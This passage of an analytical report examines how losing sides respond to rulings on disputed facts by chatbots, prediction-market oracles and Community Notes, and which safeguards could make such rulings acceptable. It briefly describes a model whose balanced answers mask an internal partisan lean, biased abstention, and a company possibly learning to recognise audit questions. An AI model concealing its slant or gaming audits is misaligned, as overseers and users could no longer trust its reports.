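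Following a link also can't show readers what the system left out. A reader who clicked the link under the first account of the raid would find a news report confirming that US forces had seized Venezuela's president at his home. The link would give the reader no sign that there had been a disputed election.

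## How do losing sides respond?

People can't object to a choice in a summary if they never notice it. Those who know a ruling went against them can accept it, sue, stop using the arbiter, try to control it, or build their own. Experiments on automated rulings are few and recent, but pollsters have often asked voters whether they trust an election their side lost.

### What losing an election does to trust

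Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026. *In Wake of Democrats' Midterm Victory* (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green, 2026) reports a survey of 10,247 American adults in the second week of that month. *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 81% of voters who had backed Republican candidates were confident that officials had counted their own vote accurately, as were nearly all of those who had backed Democrats.

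A University of California San Diego poll found much less trust. Only 52% of Republicans believed the count was accurate, and fewer than half called the elections "free and fair", as NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026) reported. The two polls sampled different people, but much of the gap is probably because Pew asked voters about their own ballot, while the San Diego poll apparently asked about the whole count. Voters have seen their own polling station but have to rely on other people's accounts of the rest of the country. People who lose an automated ruling are usually in a similar position, because they saw none of the process.

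Defeat explains only part of the fall in Republican trust. After Trump won in 2024, more than 80% of Republicans had confidence in the count. KPBS (2026) reported an earlier San Diego survey of 11,406 eligible voters, which found that by January 2026 trust had dropped by about 17 points among Republicans, 13 among Democrats and 16 among independents. If Republican trust started at 82%, for example, it was about 65% ten months before the midterms and 52% after them, so more than half of the fall came before the party's midterm defeat.

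Democrats' trust in elections seems to depend on who is president. In a July survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 58% of them expected fair and accurate midterms. The figure was 46% in April 2020, during Trump's first term, and 81% in 2022 and 77% in 2024, under Joe Biden. States and counties run American elections, so a change of president doesn't change who counts the votes. Yet people appear to judge the process partly by who is in power, well before they have a result to dislike. For an automated arbiter, the nearest equivalent to the president is its owner.

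Leaders who claim fraud probably widen the gap in trust between winners and losers, but polls alone can't show by how much. Trump refused to accept his loss in 2020. After he won in 2024, almost nine in ten voters said the election had gone well, a stark contrast with 2020, according to Connecticut Public's *Election confidence among Republicans surges after Trump's win, a new poll finds* (2024). That comparison can't separate the effect of the fraud claims from the effect of losing. The 2026 midterms separate them slightly better, since Trump's party lost but he initially accepted the results. Trust among Republicans still fell to 52%, so a leader's acceptance doesn't restore confidence by itself, at least not after years of claims that elections are rigged.

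In these polls, only winning clearly restores trust, and no arbiter can rule for both sides of the same question. Someone whom a chatbot contradicts also lacks the fair hearing that helped the litigants Tyler studied accept a court's decision.

### Accepting a correction from the other side's bot

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots to test whether people accept corrections from an opponent. Both used the same model, GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning outlets, such as the Guardian and Mother Jones, and the other only right-leaning ones, such as Breitbart and Newsmax. Each also had instructions to reflect its side's outlook. Participants saw sample lists of these outlets, and most recognised which way each bot leaned.

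The two experiments had 705 participants in all. Each person rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a bot and rated it again. In the first experiment, everyone used both bots. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
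| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct verdicts worked even when the bot and the participant were on opposite sides. For false headlines, the political distance between them made no detectable difference. But in the first experiment, trust in true headlines that favoured the other party rose less when the bot confirming them seemed far from the participant's own politics than when it seemed moderately far. If we picked one person from each group at random, the person with the less distant bot would show the larger rise 27 percentage points more often than the smaller rise.

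That exception closely resembles losing a ruling. Partisans who learn that bad news for their own party is true have to concede a point to their opponents, but they lose nothing, except perhaps some pleasure, when they learn that a damaging story about the other party is false.

People's acceptance of the verdicts should not be given too much weight, because they could not tell right verdicts from wrong ones. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when a bot correctly confirmed a true one. Following the verdicts still served people well on average, because both bots were usually right. Both bots also had to cite professional fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible, so neither was as partisan as it could have been.

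AI corrections can also change what people do online, though not by much. Hegemann's *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation* reports a study in which 1,450 Republicans scrolled through a simulated social media feed in September 2025. The posts endorsed real statements by Trump, most of them false. Participants who interacted with the feed at least once liked, shared or commented on 57.5% of the unlabeled false posts. A label from an AI lowered that by 2.3 percentage points, and one from other users lowered it by 2.1. A label from professional fact-checkers lowered it by 1.0 point, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

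Per 1,000 false posts, an AI label would have prevented about 23 of 575 interactions. The advantage over fact-checkers held up in further checks. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than either fact-checkers or other users, but the experiment didn't test this. The labels seem to have credited AI in general, and they might have worked differently with a company's name on them, since Grok's name split responses along party lines in the experiment by Renault and colleagues.

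### What an accusation of bias costs

A losing side can also attack the arbiter's neutrality. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured the effect of such an attack. They recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to change each person's mind about one of these beliefs in three rounds of conversation.

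Before the conversation, one group saw no message and a second read that AI systems in general can be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. The fourth read the same claim and true details about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a leading figure of the party they opposed.

Without any message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the lighter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced the persuasive effect by 23% and 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general caution about bias made no measurable difference, which suggests that a company can admit its model may be wrong without making it much less persuasive.

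An accusation of bias can make a chatbot less persuasive even if it is inaccurate. In one study, Republicans read that ChatGPT's data leaned left and Democrats read that it leaned right, although everyone talked to the same model. The warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive to both parties, with no significant difference between the two. People who read the stronger warning also wrote more and argued more.

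Like He and colleagues, DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people still listen to a source they see as being on the other side. ChatGPT kept about 72% of its persuasive effect even after the stronger warning. The two studies differ on how much influence such a source loses, probably because they tested different situations. In the study by He and colleagues, participants used left- and right-leaning bots to check individual headlines, and could see each bot's lean from its list of outlets. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants were defending their own beliefs and had just read that a supposedly neutral tool was biased against them.

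People may forgive an open lean more easily than a hidden one, just as they can learn from a lawyer whose client they know. Neither team tested this. Both also studied only a single session, but politicians can repeat an accusation for years, so the lasting damage could be well above or below 28%. A party that expects to lose rulings can start discrediting the arbiter before any particular ruling, without finding any errors.

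### Leaving for another arbiter

In their second experiment, He and colleagues let participants choose a bot. Most liberals (88.8%) and moderates (75.4%) chose the left-leaning bot. Among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right-leaning bot, and more than a third chose the opposing side's. On X, too, Republicans have favoured Grok and Democrats Perplexity. Switching to an arbiter that suits them better takes people almost no effort, and they can do it before an arbiter has ruled against anyone.

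Users may also stop using a model because of its owner's politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention QuitGPT, a campaign that left-wing organisers started in response to political donations by AI companies and their executives. These users wouldn't return just because the model became more accurate.

Traders don't seem to have left Polymarket in large numbers. Its main platform had a record $10.7 billion of trading in June 2026, the month of the dispute over the Iran peace deal, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). But high volume is poor evidence that people accepted the rulings, since disputes attract trading, new customers can replace angry ones, and leaving doesn't recover a lost bet.

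The losing side could do the most damage to Community Notes by leaving. If most conservatives stopped rating, the bridging algorithm would find a new divide among the people who remained, perhaps between moderates and the left. Notes could still get support from both sides of that divide, and X could still truthfully describe them as helpful to people who usually disagree. But the agreement would no longer include one of the two main parties.

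### Taking the platform to court

The clearest legal challenge to an oracle's ruling concerns a plain commercial fact. Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy) sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May 2026 and disclosed the sale in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Polymarket's contract on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May settled as "No" on 3 June, after a vote by UMA's token holders.

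Two traders who held "Yes", William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued in a New York state court on 3 July, alleging that Polymarket changed the rules after the event. They say the contract depended only on whether a sale happened by the deadline and named Strategy's own information as the main source. Polymarket then posted a clarification that, they say, in effect required public confirmation of the sale by 31 May. They argue in the complaint that if the company can add such a condition afterwards, its promise of rules fixed in advance is "materially misleading".

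The traders therefore allege breach of contract and deceptive practices. They want the $1 they say each of their shares was worth, plus damages, restitution and an injunction. Polymarket had not responded publicly when The Defiant published *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*. No decision in the case seems to have become public by early December.

Polymarket could cite its rule on clarifications and argue that a market can't wait forever for news of a sale that may have happened in secret. That argument is a good reason to state a waiting period at the start, but a weaker reason to treat a sale that happened in May as though it hadn't.

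The Defiant lists four defendants: two companies that do business as Polymarket, its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, and its marketing chief, Matthew Modabber. It doesn't list UMA or any voter. The traders evidently hold the platform responsible for the ruling even though token holders voted on it. If a court agrees, handing the vote to outsiders will give Polymarket much less legal protection than it might have hoped for.

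The same theory could apply to a political ruling. Bettors who lost on the contract about an invasion of Venezuela, for instance, could argue that Polymarket's added note narrowed the meaning of "invade". A judge would then have to decide what bettors had understood the word to mean. The Strategy case is simpler because nobody needs to interpret the word "sell".

Plaintiffs filed a proposed class action against Kalshi in California on 5 March 2026, according to *Kalshi Refused to Honor Certain Prediction Contracts with ‘Death Carveout’*. The suit concerns a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office by a certain date. American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February. The *Risch v Kalshi complaint* (2026) argues that Khamenei's death plainly meant he had left office before March, so "Yes" should have won. It accuses Kalshi of invoking a "death carveout" only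 after his death was public.

In both suits, the plaintiffs consider the event beyond doubt and challenge the rule that denied them payment. Contract law fits such claims well because it deals with what the parties agreed. It offers much less to a losing side that believes the arbiter misjudged the event itself.

Most disappointed traders never file a lawsuit. After the ruling on whether Zelensky had worn a suit, one trader who had lost more than $400,000 was talking to lawyers, and others approached the European Commission and gambling regulators, according to Protos' *Crypto traders ‘talking to lawyers’ over Polymarket’s Zelenskyy suit bet*. No legal action was under way at that point. Traders who lost less would have even less reason to pay a lawyer.

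### Pressure from governments and owners

A side that loses before an arbiter may still win elections, and it can then use the state against the arbiter. In July 2025, Trump issued an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". As Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* explains, the order seeks to limit federal purchases to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". It counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological.

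A government is entitled to choose the software it buys and can reasonably ask for neutrality, but this buyer also leads one of the camps and decides what counts as neutral. Although the order covers only government purchases, the public would get the changed model too if a company found it cheaper to sell everyone the same one.

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. China goes much further. Its 2023 rules require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so a company there can't choose to be neutral between the government and its critics.

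American pressure hadn't visibly changed the main chatbots when Brookings tested them in late 2025. All except Grok still leaned left on political questions, as they had in 2024. That was only a few months after the order, but OpenAI's model still overwhelmingly picked Democrats in the October 2026 test of candidate recommendations.

An owner can act much faster. In July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Its owner, Elon Musk, called the response idiotic and promised to "fix" it in the morning. According to Brookings, a new version the next day named low birth rates instead. The question was a matter of opinion, so neither answer was factually wrong. But a government that wants a particular answer on a disputed fact may find it easier to persuade an owner than to write a rule.

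### Building a rival

Brookings also tested two chatbots that conservative social media companies had built as alternatives to the mainstream ones. These were Arya, from the social network Gab, and Truth Search, from Trump's platform Truth Social. Brookings gave them and five mainstream bots (ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini and Grok) the 62-question Political Compass Test and a 16-question Pew quiz, asking each question three times.

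Arya was convincingly conservative. It landed in the right-most category of Pew's quiz, and it rated the Republican Party 70 out of 100 and the Democratic Party 20. It was also unreliable. Its answers varied between attempts on 42.5% of the questions, and it sometimes scrambled the words of the answer it was choosing.

Truth Search cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative and often barely relevant to the question. Its answers were still liberal, and Pew's quiz classed it as "outsider left", so a user who judged its politics by its brand and citations would have been badly wrong. According to Brookings, the likely explanation is that Truth Search runs on Perplexity and that Truth Social had changed little except the sources.

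These quizzes measure opinions, so they don't show which bot would rule most accurately on a disputed fact. Their results are also unstable. Grok moved right on the Political Compass but came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. Gemini refused to answer throughout, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused too.

Experiments by He and colleagues give a rough idea of how much partisan sources can reduce a bot's accuracy. Their left-leaning bot correctly labelled 88–91% of the true headlines, and their right-leaning one 80–86%. Both bots used the same model, so the difference presumably came from the sources and instructions. The conservative outlets may simply have covered fewer of those stories. The two bots did about equally well on false headlines.

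A rival can still be useful to people outside its own camp. If a chatbot built for conservatives rules against a Republican, a conservative has more reason to believe that ruling than the same one from a mainstream chatbot. But it counts as a second opinion only if the rival reached it independently. Truth Search's agreement with Perplexity would be weak evidence, and Grokipedia can't independently confirm the Wikipedia passages it copied.

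### Thirty flags against twenty

Whether a losing side is right to accept a ruling or fight it depends largely on whether the arbiter is biased. People often try to judge this by counting the rulings against each side. Suppose sides A and B each make 100 claims, and the arbiter flags 30 of A's and 20 of B's as false. At least two explanations fit these counts.

| | A's false claims | A's flagged claims | B's false claims | B's flagged claims |
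|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair arbiter | 30 | 30, all false | 20 | 20, all false |
| Biased arbiter | 25 | 30, of which 5 are true | 25 | 20, with 5 false ones missed |

B's supporters will see 30 and 20 as proof that A lies more. A's supporters will see the same numbers as proof of bias. Neither group is making a mistake in logic, because both explanations predict exactly this tally. By Bayes' rule,

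odds of bias after the tally = odds before it × (chance of the tally if biased ÷ chance of the tally if fair).

Both probabilities are 1 in this example, so the odds don't change. Someone who was 80% sure that the arbiter was biased should still be 80% sure. A larger tally in the same proportions, such as 3,000 flags against 2,000, would be just as uninformative.

Fact-checkers have faced objections from losing sides for years. Hegemann notes that they flag posts by pro-Trump accounts much more often than posts by the other camp because pro-Trump accounts share misinformation at a higher rate, and that this has brought them intense criticism. Someone who distrusts fact-checkers will respond to that explanation by asking who decided what was misinformation.

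Rechecking individual claims can help distinguish a fair arbiter from a biased one. Suppose auditors take ten of A's 30 flagged claims at random and find that all ten are false. If the arbiter is fair, that result is certain. If the arbiter is biased, five of the 30 are true, and the chance that a sample of ten misses all five is about 11%. The odds of bias therefore fall from 4:1 to about 0.44:1, and the person who was 80% sure of bias should now be about 30% sure.

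Detecting leniency towards B takes more work. The five false claims that the biased arbiter missed are among the 80 it didn't flag, so a random sample of ten would include none of them about half the time. Auditors would need to check 28 to do as well as they did with ten of A's. People whose claims are wrongly flagged will also complain, whereas B has no reason to report its own undetected falsehoods.

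This assumes that the doubter trusts the auditors. Suppose A's supporter thinks there is an even chance that the auditors share any bias the arbiter has and would approve its wrong flags too. The same ten findings then lower the supporter's estimate only from 80% to about 69%. Judges from the supporter's own side would be far more persuasive. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, a 2024 paper by Mosleh and colleagues that Hegemann cites, used such judges. It found that conservative Twitter users shared more links to low-quality news sites than liberal users did, even when the researchers counted only Republicans' ratings of the sites.

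Testers can also look for bias without agreeing on which claims are true. They can give the arbiter the same claim twice, once under a Republican's name and once under a Democrat's, and see whether the verdict changes. If it changes often, and mostly in one party's favour, even that party's supporters would find the pattern hard to explain away. But a clean result rules out only bias that depends on the speaker's name. The arbiter could still be biased in how it chooses its sources or defines disputed words.

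## Which safeguards could make an automated ruling acceptable to both sides?

The losing side can learn little about whether an arbiter is fair by counting how many of its rulings favored each side, so it needs other reasons to accept a ruling it dislikes. Those reasons might come from how the answer is worded, a right to appeal, or who chose the arbiter and its rules.

### Answers that both camps approve of

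It's hard to test a chatbot for political neutrality when people disagree about what a neutral answer looks like. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, leave that judgement to the people on each side. They rule out any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Of the answers left, their ideal is the one that the two sides approve of most equally.

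The researchers chose 20 American policy disputes, such as abortion and gun control, and took ten questions on each, ranging from neutral to heated, from Reddit posts. Five chatbots answered every question in their default style. GPT wrote three more answers, one arguing for each side and one giving each side a short paragraph. The 7,434 American participants each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows some of the average scores, where 0 is strong disapproval and 1 is strong approval.

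| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT with a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT by default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude by default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok by default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two-paragraph answer came closest to the ideal on 60% of the issues. Each side's approval of it was only about 0.06 lower than for an answer that argued that side's case, though conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion. The two sides rated Grok's default answers almost as evenly, but those answers were less popular, and on 19 of the 20 issues some other answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other less.

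These scores are encouraging but not high. Plain agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" counted as 0.75, so the typical reader of the two-paragraph answer was only mildly in favour. Hiding the models' names probably helped too, since naming Grok split responses along party lines in the experiment by Renault and colleagues.

### When one side is wrong

The study deliberately left out disputes of fact. Suppose we applied the same rule to Venezuela's election, with these made-up approval scores.

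| Answer | González's supporters | Maduro's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| González won | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Maduro won | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both sides claim victory | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The rule picks the third answer, which tells readers nothing they didn't know. It would pick the same answer if the opposition had forged every tally sheet, because the evidence enters the calculation only through people's approval. (X's bridging algorithm has the same blind spot, but it hides a disputed note instead of replacing it with a bland one.)

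Stray and colleagues accept that people can approve of an answer that isn't true. They reply that most disputes of fact are about which sources to trust and how to interpret them, and that people will give low ratings to misleading arguments from the other side, which should push answers towards accuracy. They offer this as a hypothesis to test. For it to work here, an answer explaining why the tally sheets look genuine would have to score above 0.6, and so beat the evasive answer, with both Maduro's supporters and González's.

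There is some reason for doubt, because participants in experiments by He and colleagues couldn't tell right verdicts from wrong ones, and people who can't spot a wrong verdict won't rate it lower for being wrong.

Tests can also measure evasion directly. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs its neutrality score with a helpfulness score that penalises vague encyclopedia prose and long answers that list facts on both sides but avoid any assessment. The helpfulness score would penalise a ruling that says only "both sides claim victory". But someone still has to decide which questions deserve a verdict, and one camp will often insist that a settled question is open.

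### What AI developers measure

AI developers publish their own neutrality tests, with a model as the judge instead of people from each camp. Anthropic's test has 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, and a Claude model grades whether the two answers in each pair have comparable depth and quality. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for humorous political stories and persuasive writing, which have little to do with ruling on facts.

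OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, including giving political opinions as the model's own and covering one side more fully. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, but that total includes many responses unrelated to politics. If 3.9% of all responses were political, the share Zu found in public chatbot conversations, the estimate would allow for bias in up to one in 390 political responses, which would still be a low rate if the grader is right.

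OpenAI left web search out of its test because search involves separate systems for finding and selecting sources. This is a serious omission for disputed facts. Search caused most of the errors in the test on BBC news, and Grok's recent preference for Republican candidates seemed to come from the pages it found.

The choice of grader can matter more than the differences between the models being graded. In *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), three models from different developers graded the same pairs of political passages. The strictest rated 85.9% of pairs even-handed, and the most lenient 97.2%. That 11.3-point gap is more than three times the improvement Anthropic reported.

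Amayuelas and colleagues also asked 11 models to write for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages. They then measured where the neutral text fell between a model's own two arguments. The prompt's language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. Most of the total variation (88%) was between prompts on the same topic in the same language, so wording mattered more than either. The researchers used only one translation of each prompt, so part of the language effect could come from the translator's choices. Even so, a high score in English is weak evidence of how neutral a model would be in Spanish for a reader in Caracas.

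Stray and colleagues found that default answers from GPT and Claude pleased liberals more than conservatives, although their developers' tests rate both models as close to neutral. Approval scores can't show whether the tests are missing a real slant or conservatives dislike some answers that are accurate.

A further problem is that an oracle must choose an outcome. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) studied a model that gave balanced answers to all 84 political prompts, even though a measure of its internal state placed almost all of them slightly on the Republican side. The paper notes that a forced-choice question removes the option of balance. Prediction markets pose such questions, so a model's balanced essays are a poor guide to how it would settle a contract.

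### A second look

People may put up with a mistaken ruling if they can get someone to reconsider it. According to the legal scholar Gilad Abiri in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), this requires an easy way to file a challenge, reasons that connect the facts to published rules, an impartial reviewer with access to the records, a short published deadline, and a remedy that fixes the mistake. A reviewer's silence shouldn't count as a rejection, and the company shouldn't choose which cases the reviewer hears.

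The systems in use meet few of these requirements.

| System | Stated reasons | Impartial second look | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket with UMA | Open debate and some clarifications, but no reasoned decision | A vote in which people with bets can take part | Usually four to six days |
| Community Notes | The note's text and links | More ratings from the same pool of users | A note's status can change for two weeks |
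| Grok's replies on X | A named source or link in 30% of replies | None, though users can ask Grok again | None |
| AI summaries | Usually links | None | None |
| Grokipedia | Citations | Grok reviews suggestions, but had decided none since April when researchers checked | None |

UMA comes closest, but a challenger needs $750 and has two hours to act. The losing side also can't learn why it lost, since hundreds of voters may each have had a different reason.

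Language models could give reasons for every ruling, since they can write them in seconds. But ChatGPT agreed with two opposite claims about voter ID laws in Forum AI's test, so a fluent explanation doesn't show that the stated reasons produced the ruling. A reviewer could learn more by running the question again without one disputed source and checking whether the ruling changes.

Abiri warns that an appeal can be merely for show. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, publishes reasoned opinions, but it depends on Meta, which limits its independence, its access to data and its influence over what happens after it rules. Abiri's more fundamental objection is that good procedure can justify how a company decides what people may post, but not why that company should have the power to decide.

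An appeal would probably do more to satisfy a user whose post was wrongly corrected than to satisfy millions of voters whose candidate lost, because only the user's position resembles that of the litigants Tyler studied.

### Arbiters that both sides appoint

Some electoral bodies give seats to rival parties. In Michigan, two Republicans and two Democrats sit on the board that certifies statewide results. In November 2020, it certified Joe Biden's victory by three votes to none, with one Republican abstaining. A sceptical Republican could see that a member of their party had approved the result. But if the other Republican had also abstained, the board would have been deadlocked, and the party didn't renominate the member who voted to certify. A board like this gets its authority from the parties, which can punish members who use it against them. Making a board formally independent doesn't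 solve this, as Venezuela's electoral council showed.

Courts get their authority from the law and from a long record of rulings that people obeyed. When the US Supreme Court stopped Florida's recount in December 2000, which made George W. Bush president, Al Gore said he strongly disagreed with the decision but accepted it, a clear case of losers' consent. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that the real loser was the nation's confidence in judges as impartial guardians of the law. A new arbiter can copy a court's procedures but has no record of obeyed rulings. Formal legal standing isn't enough either. Venezuela's Supreme Court had it, but its closed review of the 2024 result gave Maduro's opponents no new reason to accept that result.

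The closest human equivalents of a prediction market's oracle are the committees that decide whether a borrower has defaulted, and so who gets paid on credit default swaps. They operate under rules developed with the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body. Before the committees existed, buyers and sellers had to agree among themselves. In *Strengthening DC Governance*, ISDA's chief executive, O'Malia (2025), argues that these contracts could not be cleared without a single answer for the whole industry. The committees have authority because the industry needs that answer and because the contracts adopt their rulings.

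Members of the committees that rule on credit default swaps (CDS) often have money at stake, as many UMA voters do, but they face tighter rules. IFR's *Regulators keen to make CDS panel 'completely independent'* (2025) describes a design with ten banks and five investment managers. Members must send lawyers, not traders, and a decision needs 80% of the votes. Inconclusive votes go to outside lawyers for review. If all 15 members vote, 12 must agree, so the banks can't win without at least two of the investment managers. UMA's 65% threshold doesn't offer this protection, because token holders with the same interest can reach it on their own.

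The committees still have critics. ISDA commissioned the law firm Linklaters to review them, and Simon Firth, who led the review, called the conflicts of interest "significant" but said that members had handled them well. He added that the process "looks pretty funny" from the outside and that regulators would like complete independence. His judgment of how members handled conflicts may have relied on insiders, since the review's main contributors included nine committee members as well as five regulators, according to Kramer Levin's *ISDA Opens Consultation on Credit Derivatives DC Review*.

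Under Linklaters' proposals, set out in ISDA's *Market Consultation on Issues and Solutions from the Independent Review* (2024), the committees would add up to three independent members, give reasons for all material decisions, let market participants present their case, and be able to send a question to an independent panel by simple majority. These proposals are close to Abiri's list, although they were meant to fix a derivatives market. ISDA reported broad support for the independent members and for publishing decisions, but a sizeable minority objected to some proposals.

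Until recently, only the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees could amend their own rules, according to the law firm Ashurst. In July 2025, they approved changes that let a separate governance committee write the rules but bar it from taking part in decisions. In June 2026, S&P Global won the job of running the process, according to Mondo Visione's *ISDA And The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee Select S&P Global* (2026). Hall wants AI judges to have a similar division between writing rules and making decisions, but Polymarket does nearly the opposite when it adds a clarification to a contract in the middle of a dispute.

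This model is harder to apply to politics. A bank that sold protection against one company's default may have bought protection against the next, so it gains from rules that treat both sides alike. But a party always wants its own candidate declared the winner. A body with equal numbers from each camp would need a tiebreaker, and the camps would fight over who is neutral enough to be one. They would at least have a better chance of agreeing on one before the election than after it.

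### Citizens who write the rules

Citizens could decide how an arbiter should rule without judging each dispute. Abiri proposes that representative panels hear briefings from opposing sides and help write a public set of rules for an AI model. The legislature or agency that receives their work would have to adopt it or justify departing from it.

For disputed facts, a panel of members of the public could rank sources, define words such as "invasion" and decide how much evidence a claim needs. There is a good case for letting the public make these choices, because more fact-finding can't settle them. The panel could also choose the model by comparing several candidate models' rulings on old disputes, without being told which model produced each ruling. If panel members don't know which side a rule will favour next, they have some reason to choose fair rules.

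Panel members will often be able to guess which side a proposed rule would favour. In Venezuela, for example, they could guess that a rule putting official sources first would favour the government. The panel might do better to test each rule on past cases that favoured different parties, and drop any rule that its members support only when their own side wins.

It's also unclear which camps should have a seat. A method from Stray and colleagues could help, although they propose it for choosing which views an answer should represent. If a population of *n* people gets *k* representatives, the method guarantees representation to any sufficiently like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people. With five seats, such a group is guaranteed one if it makes up at least 20% of the population. A smaller group might still get one.

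Even a well-run panel involves only a tiny share of the people its rules affect. Its members may accept rulings they dislike because they helped write the rules, but the rest of the losing side may never have heard of the panel. Publishing the briefings and the panel's reasons would help those who read them, but few people would.

### Giving evidence without a verdict

An arbiter could also make a narrower ruling. For Venezuela, it could set out the official declaration and the opposition's tally sheets, note what each left out, and explain which answer follows from each rule for choosing a source. Both camps could check this ruling, and it would be far more informative than "both sides claim victory". A prediction market can't pay out on such a ruling, but it could offer separate contracts on the official declaration and on the vote count.

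If an arbiter does give verdicts, it can abstain when it isn't sure enough. Suppose a wrong ruling does harm *L*, no ruling does harm *A*, and a correct ruling does none. An arbiter with a chance *p* of being right should rule only if (1 − *p*)*L* is less than *A*, which means that

*p* > 1 − *A*/*L*.

If a wrong ruling is 20 times as harmful as no ruling, the arbiter needs to be more than 95% sure before ruling. Kota's three models were more than 95% accurate when they were unanimous and highly confident, but this happened on fewer than half of the questions.

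Models seem to have the most trouble when they should be cautious. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave three models written evidence and asked them where German and Dutch parties stood on various issues. They scored the answers for faithfulness to the evidence, impartiality and appropriate certainty. On the German questions, the average score was 97% with clear evidence. It fell to 86% when the researchers removed the relevant passage, 85% when they made that passage vague and 80% when they added a second passage that contradicted it.

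Abstention can be biased too. Anthropic also ran a test in which short stories describe two people, such as a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old, and ask which one was forgetful. When the story didn't contain the answer, Mythos 5.1 correctly responded every time that the answer was unknown. When the story did contain it, the model was right 89.9% of the time, and it was slightly more likely to respond "cannot be determined" if the right answer confirmed a stereotype. The effect was under one percentage point and did not involve political parties. But if an arbiter abstained more readily when the facts embarrassed one party, each abstention would still look careful on its own.

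Abstaining can also reward whoever created the uncertainty. If an electoral council hides its records and the arbiter declines to name a winner, the announced result stands. Counting missing evidence against the side that withheld it would reduce the incentive to hide records, though both sides would have to agree to that rule first.

Mediation seeks agreement instead of a ruling. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, which collects written opinions from a small group, drafts statements the members might all endorse, and revises them after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But the system didn't check facts, and a group can unanimously endorse a falsehood. Stray and colleagues later tested a simpler approach, and both sides approved of its two-paragraph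 answers without any discussion.

A mediator would probably be most useful before anyone knows the answer to a disputed question. It could help both sides agree on what would count as proof, such as complete results from every polling station published within a week, and on what to conclude if nobody publishes them.

### Auditors from outside

AI developers gave outside evaluators much deeper access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These arrangements concern the safety of AI systems and do not cover whether a chatbot's account of an election favours one party.

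Anthropic has taken a smaller step on politics. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) names three outside groups working on a review of how the company's models handle free expression, including political conversations. One is the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, whose involvement should make a favourable finding more persuasive to conservatives for the same reason that a Republican's vote mattered in Michigan.

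Auditors of political rulings would need the full record, including deleted replies and hidden instructions, and the right to publish without the company's approval. They would also need to test often. A test every eight hours, for example, would have caught Grok's 16-hour faulty update in July 2025. Some of the questions would need to be new each time, or the company could learn to recognise the test.

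Funding is another difficulty, because an auditor paid by the company has a reason to please it. ISDA consulted on whether a fee on each trade should fund its committees and the proposed reforms. Prediction markets could fund auditors the same way, but a chatbot's answers involve no trades on which to charge a fee.

Few of these safeguards require anyone to pay compensation for a wrong ruling. Polymarket once refunded traders after a vote it considered mistaken, but no comparable scheme exists for a candidate harmed by a false summary. The table shows how each safeguard would change the answers to the four questions about legitimacy.

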